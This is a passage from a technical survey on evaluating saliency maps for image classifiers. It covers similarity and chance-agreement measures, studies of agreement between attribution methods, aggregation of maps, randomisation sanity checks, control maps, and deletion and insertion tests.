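
$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}$$

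The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero, and the final score is the average over all windows. A window in which both maps are empty scores 1. Two maps that each highlight a single pixel in different places therefore have an SSIM above 0.99 on a 224 × 224 image with an 11 × 11 window. SSIM is also sensitive to small shifts, because the covariance compares the maps pixel by pixel within each window.

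**Distribution distances** treat a map as a fixed amount of importance spread over the image, so the scores must be non-negative and add up to one. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (Amorim, Abreu and colleagues, 2023) borrows several such measures from research on predicting where people look. The simplest adds up the importance that two maps $P$ and $Q$ share, $\sum_i \min(P_i, Q_i)$. Another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i Q_i \log(Q_i/P_i)$, which is infinite if $P$ is zero anywhere that $Q$ is not. Programs add a small constant to avoid this, but very sparse maps still score badly.

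Neither formula uses the distance between pixels. The earth mover's distance does, by finding the cheapest way to move the importance in one map so that it matches the other:

$$W(P,Q) = \min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, d_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j T_{ij} = P_i,\quad \sum_i T_{ij} = Q_j$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the amount moved from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. Three invented pairs of maps on a 224 × 224 image show how the measures differ:

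| Change from one map to the other | Intersection over union | Shared importance | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bright pixel moves by one pixel | 0 | 0 | 1 pixel |
| One bright pixel moves to the opposite corner | 0 | 0 | 315 pixels |
| A 10 × 10 block moves sideways by one pixel | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1 pixel |

The earth mover's distance can give vague maps better scores than specific ones. A map that highlights only the centre pixel is about 86 pixels from a uniform map but 158 pixels from a map that highlights only a corner, so the uniform map counts as the closer match even though it doesn't single out any part of the image.

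Smoothness can also influence a comparison. Amorim and colleagues compared maps from eight methods on images of lymph node tissue with maps from ProtoPNet, a network that classifies an image by matching its parts to learned examples. Averaged over ten measures, the maps from SmoothGrad and Occlusion were generally the closest to ProtoPNet's, and those from LIME and deconvolution, an older backward-pass technique, were the furthest. ProtoPNet's maps were soft and low in resolution, and Amorim and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured the smoother methods. Averaging over ten measures does not remove this problem if most of them favour the same property.

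### How much agreement to expect by chance

Suppose two maps each select their top $k$ of $d$ units, and the selections are random and independent. Each unit in the first set has probability $k/d$ of being in the second, so on average the sets share a fraction $k/d$ of their members. This is the chance level for feature agreement, one of the six metrics of Krishna and colleagues. It also explains their observation that feature agreement must equal one when $k$ covers all the features.

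For intersection over union, suppose each random mask covers a fraction $p$ of the image. The masks share $p^2$ of the image on average and together cover $2p - p^2$, so with many pixels the expected score is close to

$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p}$$

With masks that cover 20 per cent of the image, this is 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11. To correct an observed overlap $o$ for chance, one can rescale it so that chance becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1:

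$$o_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{o - k/d}{1 - k/d}$$

A 4 × 4 grid makes a small example. One map's top four cells form a 2 × 2 block in the top left corner, and the other map's top four form the same block one column further right. The sets share two cells:

- The overlap is 2/4 = 0.50.
- The intersection over union is 2/6 = 0.33.
- The chance overlap is 4/16 = 0.25.
- The chance-corrected overlap is (0.50 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.33, which equals the intersection over union only by coincidence.

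Even the corrected score is weak evidence about a single image. Of the 1,820 possible sets of four cells, 445 share at least two cells with the first map's set, so about a quarter of random maps would score at least as high.

The size of the masks can completely change the meaning of a score. The last column of this table takes an intersection over union of 0.40, which corresponds to an overlap of 0.57 when both masks have the same size, and corrects it for chance:

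| Share of image in each mask | Chance overlap | Chance intersection over union | Corrected overlap when intersection over union is 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

The correlation between two unrelated maps averages zero, but it varies more by chance when the maps are smooth. For two random rankings of $n$ units, its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. This is about 0.004 for 50,176 independent pixels and 0.14 for a 7 × 7 grid, and enlarging the grid to full image size does not reduce it. A correlation of 0.2 on one image could therefore easily arise by chance between two coarse maps, but would be very unlikely between two maps of pixel-level noise. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) suggests that smoothness may have raised its Grad-CAM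 correlations in this way.

These formulas give only a minimum standard because real saliency maps aren't randomly scattered. Many photographs have their subject in the middle, and two methods that favour the middle will agree on many images. Maps can also overlap without reflecting evidence for a particular class. *CASE* (2025) compares each method's map for a network's most likely class with its map for the second most likely class. On VGG, the two maps overlapped by more than half for most methods.

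A stricter estimate of chance agreement keeps the shape of each map and breaks only the alignment between maps. In *AGRI-Fidelity*, Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues (2026) do this for sound recordings of poultry, converted to images with time on one axis and pitch on the other. They explain the same recording with four models, shift each model's mask by a random amount of time, and count how many points the models still agree on. If the models agree on 200 points originally and an average of 10 after shifting, most of the original agreement is unlikely to be due to chance. A constant ventilation hum fills the whole time axis, so shifting does not change the agreement on it, and the test treats that agreement as spurious.

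A watermark that always sits in the same corner of a photograph would still produce agreement between one method's map of an image and the other method's map of a different image. Comparing such maps would therefore expose the watermark, but sideways shifts would not.

### What the image studies found

Somani and Prasad (2025), in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, applied nine attribution methods to one ResNet-50. They were interested in segmentation, the task of outlining objects, because some researchers use saliency maps as a cheap substitute for hand-drawn outlines. On PASCAL VOC photographs, the overlap between Grad-CAM and LIME, measured by intersection over union, was "often below 0.4", and it was similarly low for other pairs.

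This is direct evidence of disagreement on images, but it is hard to compare with other results because Somani and Prasad don't tabulate the scores for pairs of methods or state the threshold for this comparison. A score of 0.4 would be well above chance if the masks covered a fifth of each image, but barely above chance if they covered half. Their detailed table instead compares each method with the objects' true outlines, which measures coverage of the object rather than faithfulness. On PASCAL VOC, Grad-CAM scored 0.70 and LIME 0.46.

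*Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) also reports consistently low overlap between the top pixels of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM on chest X-rays. Its premise was that reliable methods would overlap heavily in their highest-scoring pixels. But overlap between small sets of pixels is the most sensitive to slight shifts, so the low overlap could partly reflect maps that highlight neighboring pixels rather than the same ones.

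Bitew, Almaw and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation*, give more complete figures. They cut 2,847 small pictures out of 250 blood-smear images and trained six networks to vote on which malaria species, if any, each picture showed. They kept the top quarter of pixels in each map:

| Pair | Intersection over union | Rank correlation |
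|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and LIME | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM and SHAP | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| LIME and SHAP | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The average intersection over union is 0.58, compared with about 0.14 for random masks of this size. This corresponds to an overlap of roughly 0.73, or 0.65 after correction for chance. Bitew and colleagues call the agreement modest, but it's clearly higher than the figure Somani and Prasad mention. The tight cropping probably helped, since a parasite in the middle of a small picture leaves less room for maps to differ. A mask that marked the centre had an intersection over union of 0.41 with the annotated parasite.

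Bitew and colleagues also report a score of 0.25 for random maps against the annotated parasite, which can't be right for masks that cover a quarter of the picture. Random masks of that size would average 0.25 only if the parasite filled the entire picture, and then Grad-CAM could not have reached its reported 0.76. Because 0.25 is the chance level for overlap, they may have confused the two measures.

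In *Beyond Accuracy*, another malaria study, Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) show where two maps disagree. They scale both maps to run from 0 to 1, subtract one from the other, and mark every pixel whose absolute difference exceeds the mean difference by more than one standard deviation. A separate agreement map marks the pixels that are well above average in both. On three networks, they compared Grad-CAM with Score-CAM and Integrated Gradients with SHAP. Score-CAM is related to Grad-CAM but weights the feature maps by masking the input instead of using gradients.

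Grad-CAM and Score-CAM differed over large, connected areas, which lay near the parasite's outer edge on EfficientNet-B0 and inside the parasite on ResNet-18. Integrated Gradients and SHAP differed in scattered specks that were hard to interpret. A single score could not show this contrast. However, the threshold for marking pixels depends on the differences within each pair, so even two nearly identical maps produce a disagreement map with marked pixels. This means the marked area can't show how much two methods disagree, and the study gives no overall score for any pair.

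### Whether agreement is a sign of correctness

Somani and Prasad argue that a region highlighted by diverse methods is probably meaningful, and that an outlier may be an artefact. *XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool for comparing explanations of tabular data, similarly treats agreement as a practical sign of robustness, but not proof. The argument depends on how independent the methods' errors are. Suppose two methods each find the right region 70 per cent of the time and otherwise pick one of ten wrong regions at random. A region on which they agree is right 98 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70 per cent of the time, the same as for one method alone, if they always make the same errors.

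Methods with a similar design are likely to share errors. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) found correlations of at least 0.96 between Integrated Gradients and gradient times input on brain scans. Plain gradients had almost no correlation, or a negative one, with either method. The study does not treat the high correlation as evidence of accuracy, because both methods scale the gradient by the input. On photographs with a black baseline, this scaling makes both methods score a black object as irrelevant, even if the network depends on it.

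Some evidence from text models supports suspicion of outlier methods. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained language models on sequences of words or punctuation marks with random labels, so no position in a sequence could carry real information. They then checked whether six attribution methods favoured certain positions or symbols. The method that differed most from the others was also the most biased, both here and in a test on real sentences. The comparison itself may partly produce this result, because if most methods are nearly unbiased, being far from them is almost the same as being biased. The result also doesn't show that the majority would be right when most methods share a bias. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), another study of text models, concludes that two methods with similar results are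 probably similarly faithful or unfaithful.

Bitew and colleagues offer what looks like the best evidence from images. Their networks' accuracy rose with the number of methods that supported a prediction:

| Supporting methods | Pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 251 | 73.8% |
| One | 612 | 81.0% |
| Two | 1,272 | 84.4% |
| Three | 712 | 89.5% |

But in this study, a method "supports" a prediction if its map overlaps enough with the annotated parasite, whether or not it resembles the other maps. The table shows that the networks were more often right when the maps overlapped with the parasite. This measures the accuracy of the predictions rather than the faithfulness of the maps, since a map can faithfully show why a network made a mistake.

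The table also includes images that the networks were trained on. For the 60 images kept for testing, Bitew and colleagues report that predictions supported by at least two methods were 7.3 percentage points more accurate than the rest (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 11.8). That gap is the same as for the full set, and the gaps and intervals for each species also match, which would be a surprising coincidence in such different samples. Adding the number of supporting methods to the networks' own confidence improved error detection only slightly, from 0.812 to 0.836, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

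### Combining maps

If no single map is trustworthy, one can average several. With $k$ maps $\phi^1, \dots, \phi^k$, the plain average is $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \phi^i$. A variant divides each pixel's score by the standard deviation across methods, so that pixels on which the methods disagree count for less. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) tested both on ImageNet photographs using infidelity, which measures the error in using a map to predict how the network's output changes when pixels change. On all five networks, the plain average did worse than the best of the seven individual methods but better than at least five of them, so it may be a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which method is best.

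Xu and colleagues found the same weakness when they used several voting rules to combine ten methods' rankings of patches. In their main test, they masked the top 20 patches, and a lower score meant that those patches mattered more to the network. On ImageNet with a ResNet-18, the best single method scored 0.34, the plain average 0.37, and the voting rules between 0.35 and 0.39.

Weighting the maps does not always help. Pirie's AGREE system gives more weight to methods whose explanations stay stable when the input changes slightly, but the weighted and plain averages performed similarly. Somani and Prasad give more weight to maps that are concentrated and close to the emerging consensus. Their fused map matched object outlines better than any single method on PASCAL VOC (0.78 against 0.71) and on bird photographs (0.77 against 0.72). On underwater scenes it scored 0.55, against 0.74 for Grad-CAM++,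 a refinement of Grad-CAM. Giving more weight to consensus can also favour the family with the most methods. Two of the three input maps that Somani and Prasad name, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, come from the same family.

Researchers who combine maps have a good reply to these results, which is that the weights should come from testing each map against the model. Decker and colleagues choose weights $\omega_i$ for each image that add up to one and minimise a measure of error $\mathcal{Q}$, such as infidelity. For the combined map $\phi^\omega = \sum_i \omega_i \phi^i$, they prove that

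$$\mathcal{Q}(\phi^\omega) = \sum_i \omega_i\, \mathcal{Q}(\phi^i) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \omega_i \,\lVert \gamma (\phi^i - \phi^\omega) \rVert^2\Big]$$

where $\gamma$ stands for the random changes used to test the maps. The last term measures how much the individual maps differ from the combined one, so disagreement is what makes combining them worthwhile. If one map overestimates a region and another underestimates it by the same amount, the errors cancel out.

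The equation guarantees only that the combined map scores at least as well as the weighted average of the individual scores. But with the best possible weights, the combined map can't do worse than the best single map on the chosen measure, because the weights could all go to that map. Decker and colleagues estimated the weights from 50 test changes per image and checked them on 200 new ones. The optimised map had the lowest infidelity on all five networks. On ResNet-18, it scored 2.60, compared with 2.92 for the best single method and 2.93 for the plain average. It still scored best when they replaced pixels with black or the image's average instead of the blurred values used to choose the weights.

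Xu and colleagues improved their results by filtering the explanations, keeping only as many of the top ones as they needed for the rankings to scatter around a common ranking in the way the voting rule assumes. This lowered the ImageNet scores to between 0.30 and 0.32, better than the best single method. On a second measure, based on how often masking changed the predicted class, none of the filtered votes beat the best single method. Since the true ranking is unknown, they measured the scatter around the combined ranking, which cannot reveal an error that all the methods share. They also tested whether independence matters by training models on separate parts of the data, and found no meaningful difference. But this test made the models more independent without changing the design that the attribution methods have in common.

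Decker and colleagues acknowledge that "any uniform weakness might also compromise the aggregation" and recommend combining a diverse set of methods. For example, if every method in the set gives a black object a score of zero, so does every weighted average of their maps. Adding Occlusion with a grey patch could reveal the object's importance, and the disagreement between its map and the others would be the only sign that the others had missed the object.

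## Testing whether a map depends on the model at all

If a saliency map reflects what a network learned, it should change when the network loses what it learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests based on this idea. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers, and the other trains a second network on shuffled labels. A map that stays the same in either test may have no basis in what the network learned.

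### Replacing the weights

The main version of the weight test, called cascading randomisation, has four steps:

1. Compute a map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers.
3. Compute the map again for the same image and measure how similar it is to the original.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and repeat until no trained weights remain.

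Adebayo and colleagues also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact. They randomised their largest network, an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, in 17 stages. They measured similarity between maps by rank correlation (with and without the signs of the scores), by SSIM, and by the correlation between HOG features, which summarise the directions of the edges in each part of a map.

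Vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, even when all the network's weights were random. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever the backward pass reaches a ReLU, a unit that turns negative inputs into zero. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

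With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers were randomized, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply the gradient by a factor that depends on the pixel values, not the weights, so a bright object on a black background tends to keep large scores under any weights, but their signs become arbitrary.

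Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed among the highest, as high as that of the two methods that failed. Its coarse grid may be part of the reason. *Improving Feature Attribution*, a 2019 replication discussed below, notes that coarse maps are structurally more similar before and after randomisation.

### Shuffling the labels

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly reassigned the labels of the training images and trained a network until it predicted more than 95 per cent of the new labels correctly. Such a network can only memorise the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images for both.

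Vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. Many signs changed in the Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps, but the digit remained easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

This test is harder to interpret than the weight test. A network that memorises handwritten digits has to tell the images apart, and only the strokes differ because the background is empty. A map that highlights the strokes could therefore be faithful to both networks.

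### The resemblance to an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no model. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found that they looked very similar. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the closest matches, as measured by the structural similarity index (SSIM).

They explain the resemblance with a network that has only one 3 × 3 filter $w$, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. The gradient at a pixel away from the border is

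$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{u,v \in \{-1,0,1\}} w_{uv}\, a_{i+u,\,j+v}$$

In a uniform area, neighbouring positions have the same value of $a$, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, the values of $a$ differ, and so do the gradients. Even a random filter can therefore produce a map of edges. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes a related effect in the original pictures, where the SmoothGrad map passes the test but, with random weights, looks like the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise.

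### Whether the task is to blame

Photographs with one centred object are poorly suited to comparing saliency maps from trained and untrained networks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that an untrained network may already respond to the only object in the image, as a trained network should. The two maps would then be similar because of the task, so their similarity would not be evidence for or against the saliency method.

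Their remedy is to measure the change over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S(x; M)$ is the saliency map of image $x$ for model $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is an untrained network. The original test covers only natural tasks, such as recognising digits. Yona and Greenfeld add artificial tasks in which a trained network has to rely on a part of the image that an untrained network would not.

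In one task, half the digits are missing their bottom half, and the network classifies each digit as intact or cut. For an intact digit, guided backpropagation produced a clearly different map for the trained network than for an untrained one. In another task, each image combines two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determines the label. After training on this task, both vanilla gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso alone. With an untrained network, or one trained only on ordinary ImageNet photographs, they highlighted both photographs.

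The evidence consists of example maps for two methods, without similarity scores. These examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. They do not make the method useful on ordinary photographs, where an untrained network produces nearly the same map, so a user can't learn from the map what training changed. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that if both methods pass on a suitable task, the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

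### Noise and surviving activations

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat vanilla gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on this test, although they do worse than these methods on weight randomisation. LRP passes the output score back through the network and, at each layer, divides it according to how much each unit contributed.

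Part of the conflict comes from the similarity measure. SSIM includes the covariance of the two maps, which is close to zero for unrelated noise. Binder and colleagues prove that if the averages of the two maps are fixed and their covariance can't be negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would therefore get an excellent score without using the network. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so gradient methods gain an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

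The order of randomisation matters too. Suppose the trained lower layers compute $\phi(x)$ and the random upper layers compute $g(\phi(x))$. If $\phi$ does not depend on a pixel, the output can't depend on it for any $g$, so a faithful map should give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomisation. Regions that strongly activate $\phi$ also tend to dominate the random layers above. If one group of activations is at least ten times as large as another group of the same size, a theorem in the paper implies that the smaller activations have at most about a 3 per cent chance of matching the larger ones' contribution to a unit in the next layer.

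Some networks' outputs barely change when one layer is randomised. ResNets have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it and add it to the layer's output. Binder and colleagues randomised a single late layer of a ResNet-34 and found that the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should therefore stay similar, but a noisy one would look better on the test because it would change more.

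They conclude that the test can support a yes-or-no verdict but can't rank the methods that pass. Several of them helped invent LRP, so they had an interest in the result. They also concede that blurring regions produces partly implausible images and that other ways of altering an image would give different scores. But their argument about noise is a proof, so it would hold even if the blurring experiment were wrong.

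### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test in two ways. Their "smooth" version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before the comparison and randomises the network from the input upwards. Averaging made gradient methods look worse and hardly affected guided backpropagation, as the argument about noise predicts. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. So the noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of the difference between methods.

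The "efficient" version avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts a map's scores into the bins of a histogram and computes their entropy, where $p_b$ is the share of scores in bin $b$. It then measures how much the entropy rises when all the weights become random:

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b, \qquad q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map and $\hat{e}$ is the map from the random network. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. Pure noise has about the same entropy before and after, so it scores near zero and no longer ranks best. However, a map that becomes completely uniform has an entropy of zero and gets −1, the worst possible score, even though it has changed entirely.

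On this version, guided backpropagation ranked above vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad. Randomly generated maps, which should always come last, sometimes ranked slightly above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP. Hedström and colleagues also checked whether each test gives stable results after small changes to the images or the network and different results after severe ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the efficient version averaged 0.65 over their 16 settings and the smooth version averaged 0.62, both slightly better than the original's 0.61.

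### Which verdicts survive

Hedström and colleagues report that every method they tested changed to some degree when the weights were randomized, so the original claim that guided backpropagation shows no change is too strong. However, its maps for ordinary images do stay very similar after much of the network is randomized. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021) reproduced this result on chest X-rays, and *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) did so on ImageNet.

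Vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM still pass the test, but this doesn't prove that they are better than guided backpropagation. Integrated Gradients also passes if the comparison keeps the signs of the map's values, a result that Binder and colleagues credit to Sundararajan and Taly. The usual picture of absolute values is still misleading because it hides the part of the map that changed.

A map that fails the randomisation test does not show what the network learned, provided that the randomisation changed the network's output and that there was no good reason for an untrained network's map to highlight the same region. The result applies to the specific combination of method, network and task tested. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) makes this point about the original results, which it attributes to the networks' strong built-in tendencies.

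Passing a randomisation test shows only that a map depends on the model to some degree. If every score in a perfectly faithful map were moved 50 pixels to the left, the new map would still change whenever the weights changed, so it would pass despite marking the wrong places. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats both randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient.

### Results on vision transformers

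The studies so far mainly used convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention to combine information from them. Researchers who propose new explanations for these networks often run the weight test on their own maps and report that they pass. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) shows maps degrading as layers of DeiT-small are randomized. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a low rank correlation for HiT, a transformer designed to be easier to interpret.

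*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports less favourable results from a wider comparison. It applies cascading randomisation to many methods on the transformer ViT-B/16 and two convolutional networks. After ViT-B/16 was fully randomised, maps from one version of LRP still had an absolute rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of any method. On the convolutional network VGG-16, maps from another version of LRP still had a correlation of 0.341.

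The same paper compares the routes by which LRP passes the score back through the network. After randomisation, these routes differed from the original ones about as much as the routes in an entirely random network did, even though the maps kept some of their structure. The calculation therefore depended on the weights, but much of that dependence disappeared when the method added up the routes to get one score per pixel. The failure still matters because users see only the map.

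The choice of similarity measure can also reverse the conclusion of this test. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a transformer for medical images that produces its own map. After full randomisation, the top tenth of patches in the new and original maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the chance level of 0.10, and the rank correlation was negative. Both results suggest that the map depends on the model. The cosine similarity was 0.963, which would suggest the opposite, but it is again inflated because the maps are smooth and have no negative scores.

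*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a similar split on the convolutional network VGG-16. With the network's last three layers randomized, maps from a method called SplitLRP had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the original maps, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. Neither figure shows whether the method is at fault, because most of the network was still trained and a faithful map might have kept much of its structure.

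Transformers with random weights do not always preserve a map's structure. *GeoXplain* (2026) studies Aurora, a transformer that forecasts the weather. When all of Aurora's weights were randomised, maps from Integrated Gradients, RISE and a transformer method called ViT-CX became almost uniform in three test cases with five random seeds each. These methods pass the randomisation test, although the efficient test's formula could penalise this kind of change.

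Test design can also distort comparisons between networks. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers in networks of different sizes. Ten layers are a larger share of a small network than of a large one, so a smaller change in the large network's maps might only mean that more of that network was left intact. The study also shuffles the image's pixels, which should change the map. An edge detector's output would change too, so this check can't detect a map that ignores the model.

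### Asking about another class

Another way to test whether a saliency map depends on the model is to compare the maps that the same trained network gives for different classes. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for the two classes should normally differ, so high similarity suggests that they don't depend on the model. This test uses no random weights, so it avoids the objection that a random network is nothing like the one in use.

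Some methods do poorly on this test. According to Adebayo and colleagues, Mahendran and Vedaldi found in 2016 that some backward-pass methods barely distinguish between the units they are meant to explain. *CASE* also found high overlap between maps for a network's two most likely classes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) corrects for this by computing a map for every class and removing the pixels that are attributed more strongly to another class. With random weights, the outline of a bird stayed visible in ordinary LRP maps but mostly disappeared from the corrected ones. Much of what survives randomisation may therefore be common to the maps of all classes.

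However, similar maps for two classes are not always a fault. A network's two most likely classes are often both dog breeds, and the dog's head may be the main evidence for both. Images that combine two unrelated objects, like the espresso and the baboon, make a better test if the network can recognise both objects.

Networks with only two classes need particular care. Their probabilities add up to one, so $p_1 = 1 - p_2$ and

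$$\frac{\partial p_1}{\partial x} = -\frac{\partial p_2}{\partial x}$$

Vanilla gradient takes absolute values, so its maps for the two probabilities are identical, and it fails the check however closely it follows the model. Grad-CAM keeps only positive values, so no cell can score above zero in both maps, and it passes automatically. Neither result shows whether the map depends on the model. This problem affects many medical classifiers, because they often decide only whether a disease is present.

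### Comparing a map with control maps

The remaining check is whether a map predicts better than a control map how changing pixels affects the model's output. Highlighting the object is not enough, because an edge detector also highlights objects.

Different control maps rule out different explanations for a good score. A map of random noise shows what score is possible by chance. An edge detector shows what score is possible from the image alone, and a blob in the centre shows how much of the score could come from subjects usually being in the middle of the image. A map from an untrained network is a stricter control because it depends on the image and the architecture but not on training.

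A control also must not use the information being tested. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, compares 11 methods on a ResNet, a vision transformer and CLIP, a network trained on images with captions. Its lower bound is a variant of Integrated Gradients that follows random paths. This variant still uses the trained network's gradients, so beating it does not show that a method beats a map made without the model. The study's six measures do not include a randomisation test either.

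The control should also look broadly like the map. Pixel noise is too weak a control for LIME or KernelSHAP, whose maps follow visible outlines regardless of what the network has learned. Shuffling the scores among the same superpixels would be fairer, because it would keep the outlines and remove only the network's contribution.

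## Testing whether the highlighted pixels matter to the prediction

A saliency map can depend on the model and still mark the wrong pixels. To check for this, researchers remove the pixels that the map ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes. If removing a control map's top pixels changes the output just as much, the test doesn't support the saliency map's ranking, even if the map passed the randomisation tests.

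### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two versions of this test along with RISE. The first, deletion, has four steps:

1. Record the model's probability for the predicted class on the original image.
2. Set the $N$ highest-ranked pixels to zero and record the probability again.
3. Repeat with the next $N$ pixels until none remain.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

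If $h_i$ is the probability after step $i$ of $n$, the trapezium rule gives the area as

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_{i-1}+h_i}{2}$$

In the deletion test, the probability falls early if the map is good, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first, and a larger area is better. Both tests use only the order of the pixels, so a map can get a perfect result even if the sizes of its scores are very wrong.

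The insertion test starts from a blurred image because revealing pixels on a plain grey canvas creates sharp edges that can mislead the classifier. An oval region, for example, may look like a balloon. The deletion test uses grey instead of blur, which worked badly there because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, both tests put four methods in the same order:

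| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 |

This comparison has no control map, so it can't show how much better each method is than a random order. It may also favour RISE, which computes its scores by blacking out parts of the image, much as deletion does.

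### The problem of unfamiliar images

The score may drop because the model behaves erratically on an image so unlike its training data, rather than because it has lost evidence it was using.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be by replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.7 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but a network trained from scratch on similarly altered photographs reached 63.5 per cent. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and the original network failed mostly because it had not been trained on images like them.

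They also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. When features were removed in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone.

Choosing a better baseline only partly solves the problem. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compares several baselines and finds that those that remove information more effectively also make the image unfamiliar to the model sooner. Insertion starts with an image that is already unfamiliar. The maps that score best on insertion return the model to familiar images in the fewest steps, and they may not show what the model used in the original photograph.

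Another option is to use vision transformers, which can run with some of an image's patches left out. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) report in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that this represents missing regions more naturally and avoids the biases that blacked-out pixels introduce. Convolutional networks can't use this method because they need a value for every pixel.

### Remove and Retrain (ROAR)

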